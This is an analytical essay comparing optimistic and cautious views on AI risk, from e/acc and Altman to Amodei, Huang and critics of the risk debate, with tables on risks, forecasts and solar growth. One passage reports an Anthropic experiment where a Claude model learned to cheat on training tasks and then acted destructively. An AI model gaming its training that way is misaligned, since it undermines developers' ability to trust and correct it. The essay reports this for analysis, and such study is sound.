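The name is a joke about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has put a lot of money into reducing the risk from AI. In a conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon says the founders met in audio chats about the meaning of life and bonded over making fun of effective altruists and AI safety.

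Verdon, writing as beff, bases the movement's theory on physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He argues that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more energy and turn it into disorder, and that living things do this well and intelligent ones do it better. He sees capitalism as a further form of intelligence because it moves resources towards companies and other groups that use them well. Speeding up AI therefore follows what he calls the "will of the universe".

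One of his premises comes from the biologist Ronald Fisher, whose theorem Verdon summarises like this:

$$\frac{d\bar{w}}{dt} \propto \operatorname{Var}(w)$$

Here $w$ is how well each member of a population survives and reproduces, and $\bar{w}$ is the average. If the members are all the same, natural selection can't raise the average, but if they differ a lot, it raises the average quickly. Verdon concludes that governments should let people experiment and should not direct technology from above. He expects a society under rigid central control to fall behind one that can adapt.

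This is a reasonable argument for letting companies try many products, since a bad one usually ruins only the company that made it. It fails for existential risks, because selection improves a population by removing the failures and keeping the rest. If one failure can destroy the whole population, more variety means more chances of disaster.

The physics also doesn't determine what people should want. A reader of Verdon's notes imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body feed other living things. The doctor may be right that the nitrogen in her body would nourish them, but she still has good reason to want treatment.

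Verdon doesn't think AI will exterminate people. A commenter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls e/acc a philosophy of "alignment by default", because its members expect markets to prevent an outcome that would destroy so much value. This resembles Kurzweil's market argument and has the same weakness.

But Verdon and Kurzweil disagree about what should survive. Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines and insists that the result will still be human. Verdon writes that e/acc, unlike transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings, has "no particular allegiance" to biological life. He calls himself a post-humanist and thinks intelligence will have to move into machines to spread to the stars. He likens a preference for the human form to the old belief that the sun goes round the Earth.

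This changes what counts as a catastrophe. If conscious machines replaced humanity and filled the galaxy, most people would call it an existential catastrophe, but Verdon could call it a success. Evidence about how AI behaves would not settle that disagreement, because it is about what is worth preserving.

Even by Verdon's standard, the outcome would be good only if the machines were conscious. He says people needn't worry about unconscious successors because these would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. That is doubtful, since bacteria have thrived for billions of years and few people think they are conscious. Verdon also argues that humans would never have existed if every species had feared its evolutionary offshoots. But evolution's benefit to humans would have been no comfort to species that died out, such as the Neanderthals.

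### Altman's order of priorities

Sam Altman puts safety first, at least in his published plan. In 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He sounded much calmer in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, where he wrote that the takeoff had already begun but that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

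He uses the word Singularity, but less dramatically than Kurzweil does. In his account the Singularity "happens bit by bit", and so does the merger with machines. Future progress looks almost vertical and past progress looks flat, so people get used to each wonder before the next one comes.

Altman proposes two steps, in this order:

1. Solve the alignment problem, so that developers can guarantee that AI systems will do what people collectively want over the long term.
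2. Make superintelligence cheap and widely available, and keep any one person, company or country from having too much of it.

His example of misaligned AI is the software that chooses what people see on social media. It is very good at keeping them scrolling, which they want then but may regret later. He also warns that a small fault matters when hundreds of millions of people use the same system. If 500 million people each asked one question a day and one answer in 100,000 were harmful, 5,000 people a day would get harmful advice.

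Altman differs from Kurzweil mainly in the order of events. Kurzweil expects a free market to make AI reflect human values as it spreads. Altman also trusts society to learn from its mistakes, but only after developers have solved alignment, so his plan avoids Yudkowsky's objection that people can't learn from a mistake that kills them. But the plan doesn't cover what a company should do if it can build superintelligence before it has solved alignment.

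Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that things will not turn out fine by default, and he complains that Altman's essay tries to persuade readers that they will. Altman calls the safety problems serious but gives them much less space than the benefits.

He is more relaxed about jobs. He expects "whole classes of jobs" to disappear, but thinks the world will get rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never have afforded before. He also thinks people will keep one advantage over machines, because people care what other people think and do, but don't care much about machines.

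In September 2026, after the break-ins by AI agents, Altman sounded more worried about the first step. Fortune quotes him saying he gets nervous when he hears that people think they can safely continue training because their model is "a nice guy". He then asked whose values AI should follow if different parts of humanity disagree.

Bill Hibbard had asked Kurzweil much the same question in 2005, and Andreessen asked it in 2023. Hibbard took it as a reason to regulate AI, and Andreessen as a reason to distrust anyone who claims to be aligning AI for the good of society. Altman wants the public to start discussing what limits to set. The question alone doesn't favour any of these answers, because a company that refuses to choose values for its AI will still release a system that behaves in a particular way.

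### Amodei on benefits and dangers

In his most hopeful essay, "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), Amodei suggested that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, and he hoped for similar gains in mental health and poor countries' economies. The blogger madplay explains in *Dario Amodei’s 《The Adolescence of Technology》* that the 2024 essay describes an ideal civilisation that handles the risks well.

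In that essay Amodei rejected "the Singularity", by which he meant AI transforming the world within seconds or days. He thought even a superintelligence would have to wait for cells to grow and for clinical trials to finish. He also disliked the science-fiction tone of many people who write about radical futures. But his forecast is not far from Kurzweil's. Amodei forecast progress in biology at ten times the normal pace, and Kurzweil's estimate that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade would make it eight times the rate of 2000 by 2030.

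Amodei thought most of technology's benefits would come anyway, because companies can make money from them, but that people's choices could greatly change the risks. He therefore thought it more useful to focus on the risks. He also worried that an AI company that talked constantly about benefits would sound like a propagandist. Kurzweil is at least as sure that the benefits will come, but he devotes most of his books to them.

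In January 2026 Amodei published a much darker essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). According to *Anthropic CEO Issues Urgent Warning* (2026), he thought the public mood had swung too far towards opportunity and that powerful AI might be only one or two years away. He asks readers to imagine a new country of 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, and lists five things a government should fear from it.

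| Risk | What Amodei fears | Examples of what he proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems acquire harmful goals that their developers did not intend | Training models to have good character, and examining how they work inside |
| Misuse for destruction | AI gives a disturbed person the skills of a trained virologist | Filters on biological requests, and screening of DNA orders |
| Misuse for seizing power | A government or company gains lasting control with AI weapons, surveillance and propaganda | Keeping advanced chips out of China, and limiting domestic surveillance in democracies |
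| Economic disruption | Many people lose their jobs while a few gain enormous wealth | Better data on jobs, higher taxes on the rich and more giving by them |
| Indirect effects | Rapid change harms people in unexpected ways, for example by leaving them without a purpose | Using trustworthy AI to foresee the problems |

Kurzweil and Amodei both rank loss of control and engineered pathogens among the most serious dangers. Amodei gives seizures of power and economic disruption the same prominence, but Kurzweil mostly expects progress to resolve them.

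Amodei supports his fear of losing control of AI with an experiment at Anthropic. Researchers told a version of Claude, the company's AI model, not to cheat on its training tasks, but some tasks made cheating possible. The model learned to cheat, then began behaving destructively in other ways. Amodei thinks this happened because the model had come to see itself as a bad person. The researchers largely solved the problem by telling it that cheating was acceptable on those tasks.

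The experiment counts against Andreessen's view that AI can't have anything like motives of its own. It is also fairly encouraging, since a small change in the instructions fixed the problem. But the researchers had to notice it first, and the same fault could have done real damage in a more powerful system.

On biology, Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 AI might already double or triple an attacker's chance of success at some relevant tasks. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests a smaller effect, since its results are compatible with doubling but not tripling. But it tested only beginners, so both may be right.

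Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. One remedy is the document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, which encourages the model to see itself as an ethical and thoughtful person. Amodei compares it to a letter from a dead parent that a child opens as an adult. Altman named nobody when he criticised people who trust a model because it is "a nice guy", but his remark is a fair challenge to this approach, because a model could learn to talk like a good person without reliably acting like one. Amodei would probably agree, since he also wants researchers to inspect the model's internals.

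### Huang and Diamandis

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, thinks warnings about these risks do harm. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said there was a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans. Huang told CBS News there was "zero chance" that the world would end in 2030, and that scaring people was irresponsible (Tangermann, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Promises Not to Kill Everybody Before 2030*).

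Huang may well be right about 2030, but a danger that came a few years later would still matter. It is also odd to ask for a calmer discussion and then put the probability at zero, which leaves no room to discuss calmly whether the risk is 0.1 percent or 10 percent.

Peter Diamandis writes mostly about what technology can make plentiful. In *Abundance* (2012), he and the journalist Steven Kotler give the example of aluminium, which was once more precious than gold. Napoleon III is said to have given his most honoured guests aluminium cutlery and the others gold. Then chemists learned to extract the metal cheaply with electricity, and people now throw it away. Diamandis expects clean water, energy and education to become plentiful too. He also thinks people underestimate progress because they notice bad news more than good.

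Diamandis founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. An appendix to *Abundance* discusses the dangers of bioterrorism, cybercrime and the loss of jobs to robots and AI. The book's argument that technology makes scarce things cheap, as it did aluminium, doesn't help with the first two, because falling prices help attackers too.

### Who gains from each view

Andreessen says reform movements contain "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after the Baptists who sincerely supported banning alcohol during Prohibition in the United States and the bootleggers who made money because it was banned. He suspects that anyone who earns a salary by warning about AI is a bootlegger. Safety researchers have an interest in people taking the danger seriously, but the same test applies to people who make money when AI companies grow, and that includes nearly everyone in this debate.

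Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and has announced that it will fund politicians who support its view of technology. Tech Policy Press' *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism* calls this the most common kind of corporate behaviour. Verdon founded an AI startup, Extropic, as Bankless' *Why e/acc is Right with Beff Jezos* notes. Huang sells AI chips, Diamandis runs an investment fund, and Kurzweil works at Google and advises Subsense.

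Altman and Amodei have at least as much at stake. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, written for Faster, Please! by a supporter of rapid growth, calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". Amodei's company, Anthropic, has made its investors very rich. A Fortune headline in November 2026 reported that one of them had turned $435 million into a stake worth $7 billion.

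Warnings might help such a company by making its product seem powerful, attracting cautious customers, or leading to rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. They might also frighten customers away and lead to rules that slow the company down. Bristow and colleagues say people still dispute whether AI companies benefit from talk of existential risk.

Andreessen recommends watching what worried developers do instead of what they say. This is good advice, and until 2026 it supported his side, because those developers kept building faster. But OpenAI and Anthropic have since both paused some of their work and lost time against competitors. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, also names AI companies among those who might seize power, which is unlikely to help his own company. This makes it harder to dismiss his warnings as marketing, though it doesn't show that they are correct.

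The table compares six people on four risks. "Not discussed" applies only to the text named in the first column. Andreessen is marked "solvable by progress" for pathogens because he accepts the danger of misuse but expects existing laws and AI-based defences to deal with it.

| Person and text | Pathogens | Loss of control of AI | Jobs and inequality | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, books of 2005 and 2024 | Serious | Serious | Solvable by progress | Solvable by progress |
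| Andreessen, both 2023 essays | Solvable by progress | Dismissed | Dismissed | Serious, if China does it |
| Verdon, notes as beff | Not discussed | Dismissed | Not discussed | Solvable by progress |
| Altman, 2025 essay | Not discussed | Serious | Solvable by progress | Serious |
| Amodei, 2026 essay | Serious | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Huang, remarks in Tangermann | Not discussed | Dismissed, at least for 2030 | Not discussed | Not discussed |

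## Criticisms of the risk discussion as a whole

Some critics would reject the comparison between people like Andreessen and people like Amodei. They think both sides are arguing about an imagined future while AI and the companies that build it are harming people now.

### Whether future dangers crowd out present harms

In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and singularitarianism, the belief that the Singularity is coming. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the paper traces the drive to build AGI back to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. It argues that people in these movements talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability, while their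 systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. It isn't very informative about attitudes to risk. Globaia's guide to the paper lists Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky together as singularitarians, although Kurzweil expects markets to make AI safe and Yudkowsky thinks one mistake could be fatal.

The science journalist Adam Becker makes the charge more directly in *More Everything Forever* (2025), which contains *Machines of Loving Grace*. In Singularity Weblog's *Adam Becker on More Everything Forever and Big Tech’s Future Myths*, he complains that people are solving "imaginary future problems while the world burns". The Social Science Research Council's description of the book gives work on climate change as an example of what suffers.

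The objection that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms holds only if such talk causes people to do less about those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts that it does. Critics blame such talk for hype and investment, for example, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. The paper concedes that some distraction is possible when people speak only of systems that don't exist yet and explicitly play down current harms. Kurzweil comes closer to this than Amodei does, since he expects progress to solve inequality and many other problems.

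There is also a good reason to discuss dangers that may never arrive. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* against talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The reply argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths. But this arithmetic makes almost any imaginable catastrophe look important, so people still need evidence that the chance is one in a thousand and not one in a trillion.

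### An experiment on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as a catastrophic threat, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

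The table shows how reading about catastrophe changed the ratings. The P values allow for the large number of hypotheses the researchers tested.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
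| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but not consistently less worried about immediate harms. The only sign of distraction was a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which did not recur in the larger third one. Every group in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

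The experiment can't show whether governments and funders get distracted. Participants could rate both kinds of harm highly, but a foundation that spends money on one has less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Five headlines may also have less effect than years of news coverage.

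Government action has been mixed. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on the most serious risks, not freedom of speech. This seems to narrow the institute's attention, although the risks it named, such as cyberattacks and crime, are hardly remote. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act puts duties both on companies that use AI to screen job applicants and on developers of the most powerful models.

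Talk of extinction may not hold the public's attention for long. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action. They find that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. One obstacle they name is that people underestimate exponential growth, which Kurzweil has complained about for decades.

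Experts don't seem fixated on extinction either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them which three of 24 kinds of AI risk concerned them most for the years to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent), the centralisation of power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent. Kurzweil takes weapons and cyberattacks seriously, but expects technology to work against the centralisation of power.

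### Environmental cost

The critics' charge fits Kurzweil's treatment of the environment better, because he regards it as a problem that progress will soon solve. According to Live Science, he said in 2008 that solar energy use was doubling every two years and would meet all the world's energy needs within twenty years, by which time ten doublings would have increased use about a thousandfold.

Ember, a think tank that tracks electricity, reported that solar panels generated 2,131 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 6.9 percent of the world's electricity. Electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use, so solar supplied roughly 1.4 percent of the total. In 2008, solar had generated about 12 terawatt-hours.

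| | Kurzweil's 2008 forecast | What happened by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 2 years | about 2.1 years |
| Growth since 2008 | 256-fold | about 180-fold |
| Share of the energy people use | 25% | about 1.4% |

Kurzweil was very nearly right about solar's growth rate, and few energy agencies forecast it as accurately, but he was wrong about the starting point. A thousandfold increase reaches 100 percent only if it starts from 0.1 percent, and solar supplied about 0.01 percent in 2008.

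Solar must double about six more times to meet all present energy needs. Ember found that the latest doubling took three years. At that pace, solar would meet those needs around 2043, fifteen years later than Kurzweil said, even if energy use stopped growing.

The delay matters because carbon dioxide stays in the air. Burning fossil fuels releases about 37 billion tonnes a year, so fifteen more years at the present rate would add around 560 billion tonnes. That would warm the Earth by about a quarter of a degree Celsius, according to the best estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Other clean energy should reduce the figure, but only if people build it instead of waiting for solar.

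AI adds to the demand for electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and expected them to use about 945 by 2030. Kurzweil could fairly answer that solar output grew by 474 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than all data centres used that year.

But data centres need electricity at night and in particular places. The agency expected gas and coal to supply over 40 percent of the extra power data centres will need by 2030. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 gas turbines at the Memphis site of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which did not yet have an air permit for any of them. Cheap solar panels in the 2040s won't reduce the exhaust people are breathing now.

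### How accurate the forecasts have been

IEEE Spectrum reports that Kurzweil began studying the pace of technology because many technology businesses build their product successfully but release it at the wrong time. Timing matters even more for the dangers he takes seriously than for a company that could lose money, because people die if a defence against an engineered virus comes too late.

Kurzweil's 2005 chapter gives no probabilities of his own, so readers have to judge how likely defences are to be ready in time partly from his forecasting record. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions, rating 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, or 86 percent in total. He still claimed that figure in March 2026, according to RIA Novosti.

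Stuart Armstrong, who studies predictions about AI, asked volunteers to grade 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. Thirty-four people sent in 3,078 assessments. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

| | Kurzweil's own grading | Armstrong's volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 147, mostly for 2009 | 105, for 2019 |
| Right | 78% entirely, 8% essentially | 12% true, 12% weakly true |
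| Undecided or partly right | 12% | 10% |
| Wrong | 2% | 15% weakly false, 52% false |

The main reason for the difference is that these are mostly different predictions, and the later ones were worse. Armstrong had also organised a grading of the predictions for 2009, in which Kurzweil scored considerably higher, but still well below 86 percent.

The graders also used different standards. A reader who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's report on the earlier grading, pointed out that Armstrong and Kurzweil divided the text into predictions differently. Suppose a passage says that people will wear tiny computers, that these will be wireless, and that they will project images into the eye. If only the last part is wrong, a grader who treats the passage as one prediction may call it false, while one who treats it as three may count two successes.

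According to the same comment, "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once. Kurzweil predicted that phone calls in 2019 would "routinely" include three-dimensional images good enough to make the caller seem present. A lenient grader might accept a laboratory demonstration, but "routinely" surely means more. People can also disagree about whether a forecast that comes true two years late was right.

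Some of these differences could make the volunteers too harsh. According to another comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, readers who misunderstand a prediction will probably end up with a false one, since most random predictions are false. But the volunteers had much less at stake than Kurzweil, who had an obvious interest in a good score.

The pattern of Kurzweil's mistakes matters more for the risk discussion than his overall accuracy. His predictions have generally been more accurate for software than for hardware and biology. In 1990 he said a computer would beat the best human at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. But in 2009 he expected technology to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024. He also wrote in 2005 that the resolution of noninvasive brain scanners was doubling about every year, but *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that it was not appreciably better in 2024 than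 in 2000.

Hostile AI is mostly software, while protective nanobots would have to work inside people's bodies. If Kurzweil continues to be right about software and too early about biology, the danger will tend to arrive when he predicts and the defence later. The expected date for the nanobots has already moved back by about a decade.

A rough calculation shows what depends on the choice of grading. Suppose two defences have to arrive on time, the nanobots that stop viruses and the AI that stops hostile nanobots. If each has an 86 percent chance, the chance that both do is

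$$0.86^2 \approx 74\%$$

If each defence has a 24 percent chance of being ready in time, the chance that both will be is about 6 percent. A forecasting score isn't the probability that a particular defence will be ready, and a late defence might still be useful. Kurzweil could also say that any number he gave for the chance of survival would be a guess, but even a guess would have shown readers how much delay would undermine his optimism.

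### Whether people can steer what they cannot stop

Kurzweil thinks the overall course of technology is fixed, yet he gives a lot of advice about where to steer it. That advice has little point if nobody can change the course.

The historian Michael Bess objects to the idea of a fixed course in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an appendix to one of his books. He compares Kurzweil's universe to an acorn that contains a plan for growing into an oak. Bess argues that nobody could confirm or refute such a plan without standing outside history and seeing all of it. He also thinks Kurzweil lacks a sense of the tragic, and notes that the Cuban missile crisis could easily have ended the story in 1962.

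Bess is right about the plan but somewhat unfair about the tragedy, since Kurzweil cites Kennedy's estimate of the chance of war in that same crisis. Kurzweil answers the charge of inevitability by saying that people can shape the details of the trend even though they can't stop it. He compares technology to a gas, where physicists can predict the pressure of trillions of molecules but not the path of any one. Similarly, he thinks, one could have predicted roughly what computing would cost in 2005, but not which company would make the best chip.

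Kurzweil can treat the falling price of computing as a fixed trend and still give advice about risk. Researchers can decide whether to build a machine that copies itself outdoors, and governments can decide how much to spend on vaccines, without changing that trend. But human survival then depends on such decisions too, and if people die out because of bad ones, the trend will end.

Unlike molecules, chip companies can respond to forecasts. For years the industry published roadmaps that set out what manufacturers and their suppliers would have to achieve to keep up with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Progress was smooth partly because people agreed to keep to that pace, so an agreement might also change it.

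People have also let an exponential trend stop. As *Machines of Loving Grace* recounts, trains, cars, aeroplanes and rockets raised the human speed record from about 35 miles an hour to 24,816, which the crew of Apollo 10 reached on May 26, 1969. Nobody went faster in the next half-century. Physics allowed higher speeds, but reaching them would have taken enormous resources, which governments chose not to spend. Kurzweil could answer that travel isn't an information technology and that competition over AI is much stronger. Those differences are a reason to expect steering AI to be hard, but they don't show that it's impossible.

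People would also have only until 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, to follow his advice and get the details right. RIA Novosti reports that he describes the Singularity as the point after which people will no longer be able to control AI.

### Who decides which risks to take

Even if people can shape the details, someone has to decide which risks are worth taking. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a small and unusual group has dominated the study of existential risk. They call this group's outlook the techno-utopian approach and trace it largely to Nick Bostrom, whose concept of existential risk Kurzweil uses.

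The approach combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible in the universe, which favours creating huge numbers of happy beings. Strong longtermists think people should sometimes choose whatever is best for the distant future, even when that is worse for people alive today.

These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom's original definition covers lost potential as well as extinction, so a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress falls in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, which would surprise most people.

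Kurzweil's hopes raise the same problem. He expects intelligence to spread through space and turn matter into computers, until the universe "wakes up". Becker calls this the destruction of nature and asks who would have the right to decide on it. Kurzweil suggests that using 0.01 percent of the universe's matter and energy would be enough, and would leave the rest alone. Many people might still not want him or his machines to make that decision for them.

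Cremer and Kemp cite some evidence that the outlook is rare. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90 percent were male, with a median age in the early thirties. In a survey of philosophers, fewer than a quarter accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Neither survey measured the views of the general public, and Cremer and Kemp want more research on them.

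Cremer and Kemp argue that scholars who study these risks increasingly influence decision-makers, even if the scholars don't decide anything themselves. Researchers in the field have advised the British government, and the UN Secretary-General has used the idea of existential risk in a report. Tech Policy Press' *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* makes the related point that people who set the terms of a conversation about the future gain power in the present.

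Cremer and Kemp also warn that a response to a risk can be more harmful than doing nothing. Several of the responses in Kurzweil's programme could fit this warning, including pre-emptive strikes and self-replicating protective nanobots. These would endanger people in every country, including those who never agreed to them. Cremer and Kemp propose bringing in a wider range of researchers and letting ordinary citizens deliberate about which risks are acceptable.

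Kurzweil's best reply is that a market already lets billions of people take part, since each person, rather than a committee of experts, decides whether to buy a phone or use a chatbot. But people with more money have more say in a market, and people who live near a laboratory have no say unless they are also customers.

He could add that the public can be wrong. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view may still be correct. Voters who know little about virology might ban a useful vaccine experiment or allow a reckless one. Deliberation is also slow, so it would suit deciding whether to build self-copying nanobots much better than responding to an outbreak.

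### Whether the exponentials will stop

Other critics think the most frightening technologies will never arrive, and that Kurzweil therefore worries too much. George Gilder, a writer on technology and economics, and Richard Vigilante attacked Bill Joy's warnings in a 2001 *American Spectator* article, "Stop Everything... It's Techno-Horror!" Kurzweil agreed with them that giving up research was a bad idea, but he defended Joy's view that the dangers were feasible.

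Bess thinks Kurzweil's forecasts become absurd if taken literally. Kurzweil wrote that the twentieth century's progress equalled twenty years at the pace of 2000, and that people would match it in fourteen years and then again in seven. Bess keeps halving the time. After fifteen rounds, about 28 years in all, people would make a century's progress in roughly eight hours.

Kurzweil doesn't need the time to halve in every round, however. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, as he also says, the first two rounds are close to his figures and the later ones shorten much more slowly.

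| Round | Time if it halves in every round | Time if progress doubles every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 years | 12.5 years |
| 2 | 7 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 4 | 1.75 years | 3.4 years |
| 15 | about 8 hours | about 11 months |

A century's progress in eleven months would still be astonishing, but not absurd in the same way. Bess's version becomes more relevant if the doubling time itself keeps shrinking, as it should under Kurzweil's law.

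The more general objection is that exponential growth always ends. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose list of historical milestones Kurzweil used, argues that Kurzweil has mistaken the beginning of an S-shaped curve for an exponential. On such a curve, the growth rate depends on how close the quantity $x$ is to its ceiling $L$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx\left(1 - \frac{x}{L}\right)$$

When a quantity following a logistic curve is at 1 percent of its ceiling, it grows at 99 percent of the exponential rate, so the logistic and exponential curves look almost the same at that stage. Modis therefore can't easily prove from the early data that a ceiling is near, nor can Kurzweil prove that it is far away.

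Population growth shows how misleading such data can be. In 1960 researchers at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to two thousand years of population figures and predicted, partly as a joke, that the number of people would become infinite on November 13, 2026. The growth rate peaked at 2.2 percent a year in 1963 and had fallen to 0.9 percent by 2023.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but expects a new one to take over each time. Becker replies that nothing guarantees the next technology will be ready when the old one stops improving. Kurzweil expected computers made from carbon nanotubes to succeed silicon chips about now, and they haven't.

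Becker also cites economists at Stanford and MIT who found that sustaining Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. This fits Kurzweil's theory that successful technologies attract more money and people, but that growth in resources can't continue forever. The same economists estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing steadily, which would be a 200-fold increase over a century. The country has about 1.6 million researchers, so if the effort had to come from people, nearly everyone would end up doing research.

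Kurzweil expects machines to do it instead. That would remove the limit, provided the machines become good enough before people and money run short.

Faster computers might not produce equally rapid gains in intelligence. One participant in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, dismisses Kurzweil for assuming that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would be as intelligent as a person. That isn't quite his view, since he wrote in 2005 that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" and that software was even more important.

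Becker has a stronger version of the objection. A 2022 study found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess, Go and weather forecasting. But a linear improvement can be decisive in a contest. Chess players have ratings, and a player rated $d$ points above an opponent can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, where a win is worth one and a draw half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 91 percent, and 800 points gives 99 percent. An AI that improved by the same number of points every year would soon beat its former equals almost every time.

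Exponential growth can also do great harm before it ends. Bess gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which grows exponentially until the bomb uses up its fuel or blows it apart. By then the bomb may have destroyed a city. An epidemic also stops when it runs out of people to infect. To dismiss a danger on these grounds, critics have to show that growth will stop before the technology becomes dangerous, and the technology for engineering pathogens is already dangerous. Thousands of people can assemble an influenza virus now, and they could still do so if computers never got any faster.
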